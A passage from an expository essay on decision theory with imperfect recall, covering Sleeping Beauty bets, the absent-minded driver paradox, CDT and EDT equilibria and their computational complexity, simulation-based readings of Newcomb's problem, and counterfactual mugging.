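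½ log(1 − b) + log(1 + b).

On Sunday, Beauty's expected log growth from staking a fraction b of her wealth at each awakening is ½ log(1 − b) + log(1 + b). This is highest at b = 1/3, where her wealth grows by about 9% per experiment. A thirder who considers a single bet on waking maximises ⅓ log(1 − b) + ⅔ log(1 + b), which is two-thirds of the same function, so she keeps to her Sunday plan and stakes a third of her wealth. Abramowitz also proves that a thirder who accepts only bets that make her wealth grow is immune to Dutch books, while a halfer who uses the same test is not.

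Hitchcock's Dutch book still works against halfers, although Abramowitz is right about ruin. He says that no rational Beauty would accept the bets, because a long series of nearly fair bets of fixed size leads to bankruptcy. But if the bookmaker added 0.03 to the winnings, each bet would be acceptable by Abramowitz's test to a halfer with a fortune of 10,000, and she would still lose almost 5.

The new objective does not settle which credence is right either. Abramowitz's halfer considers one bet at a time, as CDT recommends, and stakes nothing. If she counted both awakenings, as EDT recommends, she would maximise exactly the Sunday function and stake a third of her wealth. A thirder who counted both would stake three fifths, and her wealth would grow by only about 1% per experiment.

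## The absent-minded driver: when the best plan is also the best act

Beauty's bets never affect how often she wakes. The absent-minded driver also faces two occasions he cannot tell apart, but his action on the first determines whether he faces the second, so his credence about where he is depends on his own policy. *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997), which introduced the problem, describes two principles that the driver seems unable to follow together: a rational agent should keep to its plan unless it learns something new or its tastes change, and it should do whatever has the highest expected payoff given its beliefs.

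### The plan and the second thought

A driver leaves a bar and takes a road with two exits. His payoff is 0 if he takes the first exit, 4 if he takes the second and 1 if he drives past both. The exits look alike, and when he comes to one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another. He knows all this before he leaves.

Let p be the probability that he continues at an exit. It has to be the same at both, because he can't tell them apart. The plan is then worth

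U(p) = 0 × (1 − p) + 4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, so the driver should exit with probability 1/3, for an expected payoff of 4/3. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* gives the same solution. Without a random device, the driver could get at most 1, by never exiting.

Now he comes to an exit. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability p, so a thirder gives the first a credence of 1/(1 + p), which is its share of all arrivals over many trips. With p = 2/3, that is 3/5. Suppose he considers a new probability of continuing, q, which he would use at this exit and at any later one. It is worth

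3/5 × (4q − 3q²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3q),

where 4 − 3q is what he can expect if he is already at the second exit. Keeping to q = 2/3 is worth 1.6, but q = 1/3 is worth 1.8. He always knew that he would come to an exit, and yet he now wants to change his plan.

If he does change it, the same reasoning leads him to change it again. With p = 1/3, his credence in the first exit is 3/4, and the best q is 1/2. In general the best q is 2/3 − p/2, so a driver who keeps reconsidering moves from 2/3 to 1/3, then 1/2, then 5/12, and so on towards the fixed point, 4/9. He would do badly to adopt it, because it is worth 32/27, or about 1.19, a ninth less than the plan he made at the bar.

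Piccione and Rubinstein think the conflict is sharpest when the driver cannot randomize. His best plan is then never to exit. If he follows it, he passes both exits, so when he reaches one, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting now has an expected value of ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, and continuing is worth 1. But if he always acts on this calculation, he leaves at the first exit and gets nothing.

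### What the driver can control

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that planning and acting involve different considerations but do not conflict. A driver at an exit can decide only what to do at that exit, but he knows that whatever reasoning is right there is also right at the other exit.

Suppose, then, that he takes it as given that he continues with probability p at the other exit. His expected payoffs are as follows.

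| | If he is at the first exit | If he is at the second exit |
|---|---|---|
| Continue now | 4 − 3p | 1 |
| Exit now | 0 | 4 |

His credences in the two columns are 1/(1 + p) and p/(1 + p). Continuing is therefore worth (4 − 2p)/(1 + p) and exiting 4p/(1 + p), and the difference is

(4 − 6p)/(1 + p).

The two acts are equally good only at p = 2/3, where each is worth 1.6. The driver would rather continue if p were lower and exit if it were higher. The best plan is therefore the only fixed point of this reasoning.

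The numerator is the slope of U. If the driver raises p slightly, he continues slightly more often at both exits, so the slope is the gain from continuing at the first exit plus the gain from continuing at the second, each multiplied by the probability of reaching that exit (1 and p, respectively). A thirder uses the same two weights, divided by 1 + p so that they sum to 1. The slope of U is therefore zero when a thirder at an exit calculates that he would gain nothing by changing his act.

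The driver still values his trip at 4/3 in the bar and at 1.6 at an exit. According to Piccione and Rubinstein, Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern found this odd, because before setting out he would consider 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip, yet he would refuse the same offer at an exit he was certain to reach. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, point out that absent-mindedness can change probabilities without new information. In the bar, the driver's probability of ending up at the first exit is 1/3. At an exit, a thirder's credence in this is only 1/5, because trips that continue past the first exit contain two arrivals and so count twice. Refusing the offer need not be a mistake, because if he receives it at every exit he reaches, always refusing and always accepting are both worth 4/3 in advance.

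Piccione and Rubinstein accept that the driver may control only his present act, but see no reason why he must. They ask what "mysterious psychic process" would convince him that a change of mind now is a single event, and no evidence about what he will do later in identical circumstances. They also propose a test in which a computer program runs at each exit and works out the rational policy for the driver. He types Y to carry out its answer, or N to replace the program from now on with one that continues with probability p\*. The program passes if he should type Y whatever p\* is, as one might expect if it computes the rational policy. A program that continues with probability 2/3 fails, because if he believes that he typed Y at any earlier exit, and p\* is 1/3, typing N is worth 1.8 and typing Y is worth 1.6. Only a program that exits with probability 5/9 passes, and they add that it is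 easy to find other tests that this program would fail.

The driver has a reason to type N, but he would have had the same reason when planning at the bar. Typing N lets him change what happens at the second exit while he is at the first, which he could not do in the original problem. Suppose p\* = 1/3 and he plans to type N with probability r each time the program asks. The plan's value is then 4/3 + r/3 − 2r²/3, which is highest at r = ¼, where it is 1.375. If he knew about the question in advance, he would therefore plan to type N with probability ¼. The plan and the act conflict only if the driver at the exit has an option that the planner ignored.

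Other replies reach 2/3 from different assumptions. Halpern assumes that the driver reconsiders only at the first exit, where the value of a new policy is U. Piccione and Rubinstein object that a driver who decides not to change his plan has no reason to rule out being at the second exit. Itzhak Gilboa replaces the driver with two agents who are equally likely to come first and who each take the other's behaviour as given. This game has an equilibrium in which both continue with probability 2/3. In another equilibrium, one agent always exits and the other always continues, which gives an expected payoff of ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, more than any real driver can expect.

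Piccione and Rubinstein conclude that the standard way of describing such problems is ambiguous because it doesn't specify whether the driver can revise his plan, bind himself for later or randomise. They think decision theory cannot give a single sharp answer. They are right that the map and the payoffs don't determine what he can control. Randomising is also important because the solution in Aumann, Hart and Perry's reply depends on it. A driver who always takes the same action, whether continuing or exiting, would rather take the other. But if he can randomise and it is clear what he controls, his best plan gives him no reason to deviate at the exit.

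### Matching the credence to the decision theory

A driver who treats his present choice as evidence about his other choices can still reach 2/3 if he does so consistently. The reasoning that led to 4/9 lets a new policy affect only later exits. For an evidentialist, choosing q now is also evidence that he used q at the first exit, if he has already passed it. He also needs the halfer's rule for credences, which gives each complete trip the probability it had at the bar and divides that probability equally among the exits on the trip. Every trip includes an exit, so an evidential halfer values policy q at U(q) and chooses 2/3.

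The other two combinations fail, as they did with Beauty's bets. A causal halfer's credence that he is at the first exit is 1 − p/2, which is too high for someone who considers one exit at a time, so he continues too often. An evidential thirder values q at 2q(4 − 3q)/(1 + q), which counts the longer trips twice, and he exits too often.

| Driver's reasoning | Fixed point: probability of continuing | Value at the bar |
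|---|---|---|
| CDT with thirding | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| EDT with halfing | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| CDT with halfing | 0.743 | 1.316 |
| EDT with thirding | 0.528 | 1.275 |
| Changes this exit and later ones, with thirding | 0.444 | 1.185 |

The two successful pairings are those that Briggs recommended for Beauty, and they work for every decision problem with imperfect recall and a single agent who can randomise. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues state this general result in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023). An *information set* is a group of occasions that the agent cannot tell apart. Thirding gives each occasion in the set a credence equal to its probability of being reached divided by the expected number of visits to the set. Halfing, in the form they use, gives each complete course of events that includes a visit a credence equal to its original probability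 divided by the probability of visiting the set at least once. Piccione and Rubinstein had introduced both rules under other names.

A *CDT equilibrium* is a policy that an agent with thirding credences would never want to change on a single occasion, assuming it follows the policy on every other occasion, including those it can't tell apart from this one. An *EDT equilibrium* is a policy that an agent with halfing credences would not want to change throughout any one information set, assuming it follows the policy everywhere else. Both definitions apply only to information sets that the agent has some chance of reaching. Tewolde and colleagues credit Oesterheld and Conitzer, and earlier work by Piccione and Rubinstein, with the theorem that every ex ante optimal policy is an EDT equilibrium and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium.

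For EDT, this holds because a halfer that changes its policy throughout an information set ranks the alternatives exactly as a planner would. If the planner can't improve the policy, neither can the halfer. For CDT, it holds for the same reason as in the driver's case. At any information set, the thirder's value for an act, multiplied by the expected number of visits, equals the slope of the plan's value as that act becomes more likely.

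The theorem also implies that both kinds of equilibrium always exist. The value of a policy is a polynomial in its probabilities, so it is continuous, and the probabilities range over a closed and bounded set. Some policy therefore maximizes the value, and that policy is an equilibrium of both kinds. If no course of events visits the same information set twice, thirding and halfing give the same credences and the two kinds of equilibrium coincide.

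Unlike the ex ante optimum in Newcomb's problem or Death in Damascus, the driver's best plan gets none of its value from a prediction. His policy affects the outcome only at the exits, and he takes into account that he might be at either one. Whether a prediction can count as another point at which the agent might be choosing depends on how the predictor makes it.

### Fixed points that are not optimal

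The theorem does not say that every equilibrium is optimal. The original driver has only one fixed point because U rises to a single peak. Change his payoffs to 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for driving past both, and the plan is worth 1 − p + 2p². Continuing now is then better than exiting now by

(4p − 1)/(1 + p).

This has three CDT equilibria.

| Probability of continuing | Why the driver does not want to change | Value at the bar |
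|---|---|---|
| 0 | He must be at the first exit, and if he passed it he would take the second | 1 |
| ¼ | Both acts are equally good | 0.875 |
| 1 | Exiting would lose him at least 1 | 2 |

The middle equilibrium is the worst possible policy, since U is at its minimum there. The driver still has no reason to change a single act, because the slope of U is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum. An evidentialist, by contrast, compares policies for both exits at once, so always continuing is the only EDT equilibrium. With a single information set, the EDT equilibria are always exactly the optimal policies.

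An agent with more than one information set can also be stuck at a poor EDT equilibrium. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, a player chooses left, centre or right, and then X or Y. If she first chooses left, she chooses a direction again without knowing that she has already done so. She wins 5 for left, then right, then X, and 1 for going right at once and then choosing Y. Otherwise she wins nothing.

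The best policy is to choose left and right with probability ½ each and then X, which is worth ½ × ½ × 5 = 1.25. Always choosing right and then Y is worth only 1, but it is an EDT equilibrium. Right is her best direction if she plans to choose Y, and Y is her best letter if she always goes right at once, so she can improve only by changing both parts of her policy together. Always choosing centre and then X is worth 0, but it is a CDT equilibrium because no single change would earn her anything. It is not an EDT equilibrium, since she would gain by mixing left and right on every occasion.

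The optimum is always a fixed point, but other policies may be fixed points too, so an agent that wants the optimum still has to compare the values of the equilibria. This comparison never excludes the best policy from the start, whereas Arntzenius's rule for choosing among equilibria can.

When a forgetful player faces an opponent, the game may have no Nash equilibrium. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a forgetful penalty shoot-out, in which a striker chooses a side before the whistle and again just before she kicks, when she no longer remembers her first choice. She can score only if her choices match. The goalkeeper also chooses a side. As in Matching Pennies, both players would have to randomise evenly in a Nash equilibrium. But if the striker does this, her choices fail to match half the time, and she would do better to choose left on both occasions.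 The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium. Kakutani's theorem does not apply because it requires a player's best replies to form a convex set. Against a goalkeeper who randomises evenly, always left and always right are both best replies for the striker, but randomising at each choice is not. The game does have a CDT equilibrium, as every such game does, because CDT considers one choice at a time.

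### How hard it is to find them

The driver's problem is easy to solve by hand, but larger problems of this kind can be hard. Tewolde and colleagues showed in 2023 that finding the best policy is at least as hard as deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied, for which nobody knows a fast general method. Their proof turns the formula into a game. The game starts with a randomly chosen clause of the formula, and the player says whether each variable in it is true or false. She does not know which clause was chosen or what she has already answered, so she has to treat a variable the same way wherever it occurs. She wins 1 if her answers make the clause true. A policy that is certain to win exists exactly when some assignment of truth values makes every clause true.

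The 2024 paper by Tewolde and colleagues collects the results for single-player problems.

| What one is looking for | Very high precision | Moderate precision |
|---|---|---|
| Whether some policy reaches a given value | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| An EDT equilibrium | PLS-complete | Polynomial time, if the number of acts per information set is fixed |
| A CDT equilibrium | CLS-complete | Polynomial time |

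"Polynomial time" means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. PLS and CLS are classes of problems that one can solve by making small improvements until no more are possible. A solution always exists, but reaching it may take an enormous number of steps. PLS covers searches among separate options, and CLS covers searches over a continuous range. CLS consists of the problems in both PLS and PPAD, the class in which a fixed-point argument guarantees a solution, as it does for Nash equilibria in ordinary games. Finding a CDT equilibrium is in CLS, the smaller class, so it should be no harder than finding an EDT equilibrium, and both should be easier than finding the optimum.

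Finding a *good* equilibrium is harder. Tewolde and colleagues also proved in 2023 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a problem has a CDT equilibrium worth at least a given amount, and the same is true of EDT equilibria. Finding the best fixed point is therefore about as hard as finding the best policy. They ask whether the relative ease of finding CDT equilibria counts in favour of that concept, at least for some purposes. It is a good reason to use them as an approximation, but it hardly makes it rational for a driver to settle for a policy at a local minimum of expected payoff.

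### How the fixed points compare in practice

How much an agent loses by looking for any fixed point instead of the best policy is partly an empirical question. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, built 61 test problems to study it, the largest with more than 20 million nodes in the decision tree. They used three types of problem:

- In the simulation problems, a tester may run an AI agent in simulation several times, and deploys it only if it behaves well each time. The agent cannot tell a test from deployment, so its position is much like the driver's.
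- In the detection problems, the agent looks for suitable candidates, such as blood donors, in a network, and for reasons of privacy it has to forget everyone it finds unsuitable.
- The remaining problems are random decision trees.

They compared Gurobi, a commercial program that searches for the true optimum, with several methods that look only for a CDT equilibrium. *Gradient descent* repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that improves the policy fastest. AMSGrad is a version that adjusts its step sizes as it runs. *Regret matching* keeps a running total, for each act, of how much better that act would have been than the current policy, and chooses acts in proportion to their positive totals. It resembles the add-and-rescale rule that brought the traveller in Damascus to equilibrium, but it also counts gains from earlier rounds. A variant, RM+, resets negative totals to zero.

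Each of these methods started from 12 random policies, usually with a limit of four hours. The table gives a selection of the results.

| Method | Problems on which it converged | Problems on which it found the best value of any method |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| RM+ | 90.2% | 70.5% |

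Tewolde and colleagues report that regret matching consistently outperforms the usual methods, often by orders of magnitude. Their figures support this for plain gradient descent but not for AMSGrad, which converged on more problems than any form of regret matching. AMSGrad was also the fastest to converge on 37.7% of the problems, compared with 29.5% for regret matching. However, Tewolde and colleagues tuned AMSGrad by trying 27 settings for each problem and keeping the best, whereas regret matching has no settings to tune. Regret matching also tended to find better policies, and nobody has yet explained why.

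In the simulation and detection problems that Gurobi could solve, the equilibria found by the better methods were optimal. But in one random problem with about 42,000 nodes, Gurobi ran out of time with a policy worth 0.69, while RM+ converged to an equilibrium worth 0.65. In another with about 35,000 nodes, Gurobi had a policy worth 1.00 and no other method got above 0.95. These losses are small, but the optimum is unknown for most of the larger problems, so nobody knows how far the equilibria fall short of it.

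They can fall far short of the best policy. Tewolde and colleagues construct a family of problems in which the agent chooses a single probability x, and the policy is worth (xᵏ − ε)²/ε. When ε = 0.01 and k = 100, the policy x = 1 is worth about 98 and x = 0 is worth 0.01, but the value declines as x rises from 0 to about 0.955. A method that starts at a random point has a 95.5% chance of starting in that range, and from there gradient descent and regret matching both move toward x = 0.

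## Whether the decision maker might be the predictor's simulation

Someone facing Newcomb's boxes may be in the same position as the driver at an exit, who had to allow for being at either of two places, if the predictor works by simulating her in detail. The same deliberation then happens twice, once inside the predictor and once in front of the real boxes, and she may be unable to tell which is hers. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, so a causalist who takes this possibility seriously has a causal reason to take one box.

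### A copy inside the predictor

In *Dude, it’s like you read my mind* (2005), Aaronson begins with how hard the prediction is. A person could base her choice on anything in her head, such as whether the total number of letters in a few names she remembers from summer camp is odd. Anyone who can reliably predict that choice should therefore be able to predict everything else about her. Aaronson calls the task "you-complete". He also defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour, so by definition a reliable predictor contains another copy of you.

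A reader of Aaronson's blog objected that the predictor has to forecast only one choice, which may involve only a small part of the brain. Aaronson answered that the predictor must capture anything that could affect the choice. The same reader pointed out that if this solution became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether a person accepted it. This is a problem for the argument, because someone who takes one box on principle is easy to predict without a simulation, and so has less reason to think that she might be a simulation.

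Neal (2006) made a similar argument in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. He relied on functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, and concluded that the simulation would be a second conscious being. FQxI's *Outside the Box* reports that several researchers reached the idea independently, and that the resulting advice is always to assume you are the simulation.

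The argument needs much less than that. Let c be the agent's credence that she is the simulation, and suppose that even then she wants the real person to get the money. Taking one box gains $1,000,000 if she is the simulation and loses $1,000 if she is not, so

U(one box) − U(both boxes) = 1,000,000c − 1,000(1 − c).

At c = ½ this is $499,500. It is positive whenever c is above 1/1001, so a causalist should take one box even if she thinks she is almost certainly real.

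### Near-perfect prediction

In his 2026 paper, Neal uses the argument only for near-perfect predictors, since weaker ones can rely on ordinary statistics. He grants that the simulation may be impossible. A quantum state cannot be copied exactly without disturbing the original, and nobody knows whether a coarser copy of a brain would choose as the original does. If it would, the real person's winnings depend on whether the person or the simulation is choosing, and on what the other one does.

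| | You are real; the simulation took one box | You are real; the simulation took both | You are the simulation; the real you takes one box | You are the simulation; the real you takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

Neither act dominates, because the argument for two boxes assumes that nothing the agent does now can change what is in the opaque box, and this is false if she is the simulation. With a credence of ½ in being the simulation, CDT favours one box by $499,500, whatever the predictor's accuracy R. EDT favours it by $999,000 × R, which is almost twice as much when R is near 1, because EDT also counts what her choice reveals about the other copy's choice.

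Neal concedes that this may violate the terms of the problem, which require the agent to know her situation. An agent who may be a simulation does not know whether the real boxes are already full. Neal thinks anyone who insists on the original terms must conclude that Newcomb's problem with a near-perfect predictor cannot arise. On either view, the strong intuition that one should take one box when R is close to 1 is no longer a reason to prefer EDT to CDT.

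### When the predictor runs several simulations

If single simulations are unreliable, the predictor might run three and follow the majority. Suppose that the real person and the three simulations each take one box with probability p, using separate random devices. A majority of the simulations takes one box with probability q = 3p² − 2p³, and the expected payoff is

1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − p).

This is highest at p = 0.99983, where it is eight cents more than the million she would get by always taking one box, so randomising can be best. A simulation that rarely takes both boxes almost never changes the majority, while the real person earns another $1,000 each time she takes both.

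To the person choosing, the credence of being real is ¼. One-boxing then has a causal advantage of

¾ × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000 − ¼ × 1,000,

because a simulation affects the prediction only if the other two disagree. The advantage is zero at p = 0.99983, and the policy is stable, since a slightly higher p makes two-boxing better and a slightly lower one makes one-boxing better. For Neal, this refutes the idea that the real and simulated participants are one person who must always choose alike.

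However, the advantage is also zero at p = 0.00017 and negative below that. Someone who is sure that all her copies take both boxes thinks her own choice cannot change the majority, so she does best to take both. Always two-boxing is therefore ratifiable too, although it is worth only $1,000. In this version, a causalist who thinks she may be a simulation still needs a reason to prefer the better fixed point.

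### Replacing the predictor with simulations

Cooper and colleagues ask whether the approach works for Newcomb-like problems in general. In their setting, the agent chooses a policy π, and the world contains a number of *dependants*, which are the parts of it that track the policy. A dependant may be a predictor, a twin or the agent herself at the moment of acting. Dependant j has a dependence function Fⱼ and follows the policy Fⱼ(π). The problem then runs as follows:

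1. Chance selects a starting state.
2. The dependant assigned to that state draws an act from its policy.
3. The act, perhaps together with chance, determines the next state.
4. The last two steps repeat until the problem reaches a final state, which fixes the agent's utility.

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor acts first and the real agent second. The real agent's dependence function returns the policy π unchanged. If every dependant were an exact copy in this sense, a causal thirder could ratify the ex ante optimal policy, as in the absent-minded driver problem. The plan is therefore to replace each dependant with simulations of the agent that have the same effect.

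Cooper and colleagues model a 75%-accurate predictor as one that tosses a coin. On Heads it guesses at random, and on Tails it simulates the agent and predicts whatever the simulation does. A one-boxer then finds a full box with probability ½ × ½ + ½ = ¾ and a two-boxer with probability ¼, which matches the 75% accuracy.

The agent is now in Beauty's position, because she decides once after Heads and twice after Tails. Her credence in being the simulation is ¼ if she is a halfer and ⅓ if she is a thirder. With the usual prizes, a causal decision theorist takes one box on either credence, but if the large prize is only $2,500, her choice depends on which credence she has. One-boxing is then worth $1,875 ex ante and two-boxing $1,625. For a causal thirder, one-boxing is worth ⅓ × $2,500 − ⅔ × $1,000 ≈ $167 more than two-boxing, so she takes one box. For a causal halfer, the difference is ¼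 × $2,500 − ¾ × $1,000 = −$125, so she takes both.

### Which dependence functions allow this

When a simulated agent randomises, the predictor sees only the act it chose, not the probability of that act. If the predictor runs N independent simulations, the chance of any given series of acts is a product of N of the agent's probabilities, so the predictor's behaviour must be a polynomial function of those probabilities. Cooper and colleagues prove that an exact model with N simulations exists if and only if the dependence function is a polynomial of degree at most N that can be written without negative coefficients when the probability of each act is treated as a separate variable.

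The function 4p(1 − p) fails this test. A dependant with this function is certain to cooperate if the agent cooperates with probability ½, and certain not to if she always does the same thing. But N simulations of an agent who tosses a fair coin may all do the same thing, and the dependant then cannot tell her from an agent who always does the same thing. It would therefore sometimes respond wrongly to one of them, which the function rules out.

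A more complicated example meets the condition. Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with her twin Theodora, who chooses twice, forgets the first occasion, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 2 if neither does and 0 if only Dorothea does. She thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

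F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora would behave exactly this way if, on each occasion, she ran three simulations of Dorothea, did what the majority did with probability 5/6, and otherwise did the opposite. She would run six simulations over two occasions, so as a thirder, Dorothea has a credence of 6/7 that she is one of them. Three policies are ratifiable.

| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Ex ante value | |
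|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | No single simulation can change the majority |
| 0.36 | 1.68 | The worst policy there is |
| 0.88 | 2.19 | The best policy there is |

In a second version, F(p) = √(0.8p + 0.1), which is not a polynomial, so no exact model exists. Cooper and colleagues approximate it by supposing that Theodora runs N simulations and applies F to the share that cooperated. If the dependence functions are continuous, such models approximate the original problem arbitrarily well as N grows, and their optimal policies converge to optimal policies of the original. In this version, for large N, the only ratifiable policy is to always cooperate, which is also optimal.

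The method needs care because its result can depend heavily on the series of approximations chosen. Adding tiny ripples to the approximating functions hardly changes them, but it can create new ratifiable policies at the peaks and troughs. In one simple problem, every policy is the limit of ratifiable policies for some such series. The best policy, however, is a limit for every such series.

### Generalised Generalised Thirding

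The last proposal does without simulations. "Generalised Thirding" is the rule that the driver used, which makes the credence in a state proportional to the expected number of visits to it. Cooper and colleagues multiply that number by a weight for the dependant that acts there, and call the result *Generalised Generalised Thirding* (GGT):

P(s | π) = ρ(s) · N(s) / Σ ρ(s′) · N(s′), summed over the states s′.

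N(s) is the expected number of visits to s under policy π, and ρ(s) is the weight. The agent also needs a view about what her act would do if she were the dependant. With two acts, let f(p) be the probability that the dependant does the first act when the agent's policy is p. Let t₁ and t₂ be the probabilities that it does the first act if she, in its place, chooses the first or the second. They must satisfy

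p·t₁ + (1 − p)·t₂ = f(p) and ρ(t₁ − t₂) = f′(p).

The first condition requires the agent's expectations to match how the dependant behaves. The second requires the weight multiplied by the effect of her act to equal the slope of the dependence function. A larger weight therefore goes with a smaller effect, and infinitely many weights are possible. The table applies three models to the predictor that is right 75% of the time, with the usual prizes.

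| Model of the prediction | Credence in being the simulation or prediction | Effect of one-boxing there on the chance of a full box | Causal gain from one-boxing | Gain × total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coin decides whether to simulate | 1/3 | 1 | $332,667 | × 1.5 = $499,000 |
| A prediction with weight 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | $249,500 | × 2 = $499,000 |
| A prediction with weight 3 | 3/4 | 1/6 | $124,750 | × 4 = $499,000 |

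The last column is the same each time because $499,000 is the slope of the policy's ex ante value. This is the idea behind the main theorem. If the dependence functions are differentiable, a policy is ratifiable under GGT exactly when the slope of the ex ante value at that policy is zero or negative in the direction of each act. Every ex ante optimal policy meets this condition, but other policies may too. Dorothea's worst policy meets it because the slope is also zero at a minimum.

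The rule also reconciles the two answers in Death in Damascus. The traveller's best policy was to go to Aleppo with probability 0.475, but a causalist who knew this was his policy would gain 50 by staying. Now suppose he thinks he is equally likely to be the real traveller or Death's prediction of him. If he is the prediction, choosing to go sends Death to Aleppo, and the real traveller survives with probability 0.525 instead of 0.475, a gain of 50. This gain from going cancels the gain from staying, so 0.475 becomes ratifiable.

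### Can one be a prediction?

If the predictor runs a conscious simulation of the agent, she might be that simulation. For predictions made without one, Cooper and colleagues suggest that whether she identifies with an entity should perhaps depend only on how it behaves or functions. If it will do exactly what she does, she could treat it as an exact copy.

Their rule applies much more widely than this, because a dependence function records how the agent's expectations about something vary with her policy, whatever the reason. A predictor that knows only her birthplace and diet would qualify if her policy were evidence about which group she belongs to, and she would have to give some credence to being an entry in its records. The formula also doesn't exclude a lesion that is correlated with her policy, though it is hard to see what it would mean to make a choice as a lesion. Neal avoids this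 difficulty by restricting the argument to conscious simulations, but then he has no causal case for one-boxing against any other predictor.

The beliefs may also conflict with what the agent can see. If twins wear shoes of different colours, each knows which twin she is. Cooper and colleagues point out that a causalist who uses this knowledge may be unable to ratify the ex ante optimal policy, so they let the agent give credence to positions that do not match her observations. The agent would then be ignoring evidence she has, like an evidential Beauty who ignores the colour of her room.

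### Whose money is it?

Aaronson stipulates that the simulation wants the real person to earn as much as possible. But the predictor will presumably end the simulation soon after the choice, so a simulation that cares only about itself has nothing to gain. An agent who cares only about herself should therefore choose as if she were real, since her choice makes no difference to her if she is simulated. CDT then recommends taking both boxes again.

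Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre, because the simulation's thoughts are nearly identical to the real person's and she is never sure that she isn't the real person. He also doubts that it is coherent, because people change from minute to minute, and somebody who cared only about the exact person she is now would not care about her own future. This argument is not decisive, since ordinary self-concern is concern for one continuous life, and the simulation's life does not continue as the real person's. In Newcomb's problem, though, the agent needs very little concern for the real person to justify taking one box. With a credence of ½ in being the simulation, she should take one box if she values a dollar for the real person more than a tenth of a cent for herself.

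Dorothea's case is more demanding. She cares only about her own prison sentence, yet she has to think that she is probably part of Theodora's decision and, even as part of it, still want what is best for Dorothea.

### Is the rule made to fit the answer?

Cooper and colleagues openly look for beliefs that would justify the ex ante optimal policy. They require that these beliefs not depend on the utilities, so one cannot invent a new set for every payoff table. But because the weights can be chosen freely, an agent can have a credence of 1/2 or 3/4 in being the prediction and reach the same decision. Her decision depends only on the combination of that credence and her view of what her act would do if she were the prediction, and the slope of the dependence function fixes this combination.

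They also consider a rule that looks at least as natural, which applies the dependence function directly to the choice of an agent who is the prediction. They reject it because its recommendations are not intuitive and can exclude the ex ante optimal policy, so they are judging the rule partly by whether it gives the answer they want. A causalist need not want that answer. If the predictor goes by her genes, then at any time after her birth she would still plan to take both boxes, since no plan could change the prediction. The theorem shows that CDT agrees with ex ante evaluation if the agent's beliefs are suitably chosen, but it does not show that a causalist ought to hold those beliefs.

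### Where no such beliefs exist

For some discontinuous dependence functions, no reasonable beliefs make the ex ante optimal policy ratifiable. Cooper and colleagues call a theory of self-locating belief *faithful* if it always gives some credence to being an exact copy of the agent that has a chance of existing, and treats choosing an act there as making that act more likely. They call it *fanciful* if it ever gives credence to a state that has no chance of occurring. They prove that in at least one problem, the only ex ante optimal policy is not ratifiable under any theory that is faithful but not fanciful.

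Suppose the predictor fills the box whenever the probability of one-boxing is at least ½. The best policy is then to one-box with probability exactly ½, which is ratifiable only if the agent is indifferent between the two acts. She is indifferent only if her expected loss from one-boxing in case she is real equals her expected gain in case she is the prediction. Doubling the small prize doubles the loss but leaves the best policy unchanged, so if her beliefs about which she is cannot depend on the prizes, she cannot be indifferent both before and after the change.

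Their results also assume that the agent and her copies randomise independently. Suppose the seller of the two $1 boxes simulates the buyer and puts $3 in a box that the simulation does not buy, choosing the box at random if it buys neither. If the buyer's and the simulation's random draws are independent, the best policy is to choose a box by tossing a coin, and this is also the only ratifiable policy for a causal thirder. If the draws always match, the buyer never finds the money in the box he buys, and his best policy is to buy nothing. But as long as he gives any credence to being the real buyer, he prefers, as in the original sale, to buy whichever box he thinks the simulation is less likely to have bought, so he still loses his dollar even if he thinks he might be the simulation.

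## Choosing a policy before the evidence arrives

A causalist can arrive at the ex ante optimal policy by reasoning that she may be the predictor's simulation. According to other theories, she should simply work out which policy was best before she made any observation and follow it, even if what she has since learned makes another act look better.

Once the agent has observed something, CDT and EDT compare the acts now open to her, using credences that take the observation into account. Policy evaluation compares whole policies by the credences she had beforehand:

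V(π) = Σ P(w | π) · u(w), summed over the possible courses of events w,

where P(w | π) is the probability of w if her policy is π. If nobody responds to her policy, the two methods agree, because the best policy consists of the best act for each observation. They can disagree when somebody responds to what she *would* do after an observation, since part of the value of doing it then lies in cases where she never makes that observation.

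### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov gives an extreme example in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On Tails it asks the agent for $100. On Heads it gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on Tails. She first hears of the game when Omega tells her the coin has landed Tails and asks for the money, and she will never meet Omega again.

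Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and refusing is worth nothing. But once she knows the coin landed Tails, paying costs her $100 and brings her nothing. CDT and EDT both imply that she should refuse at that point, but that she should have bound herself to paying if she had heard about the game before the toss.

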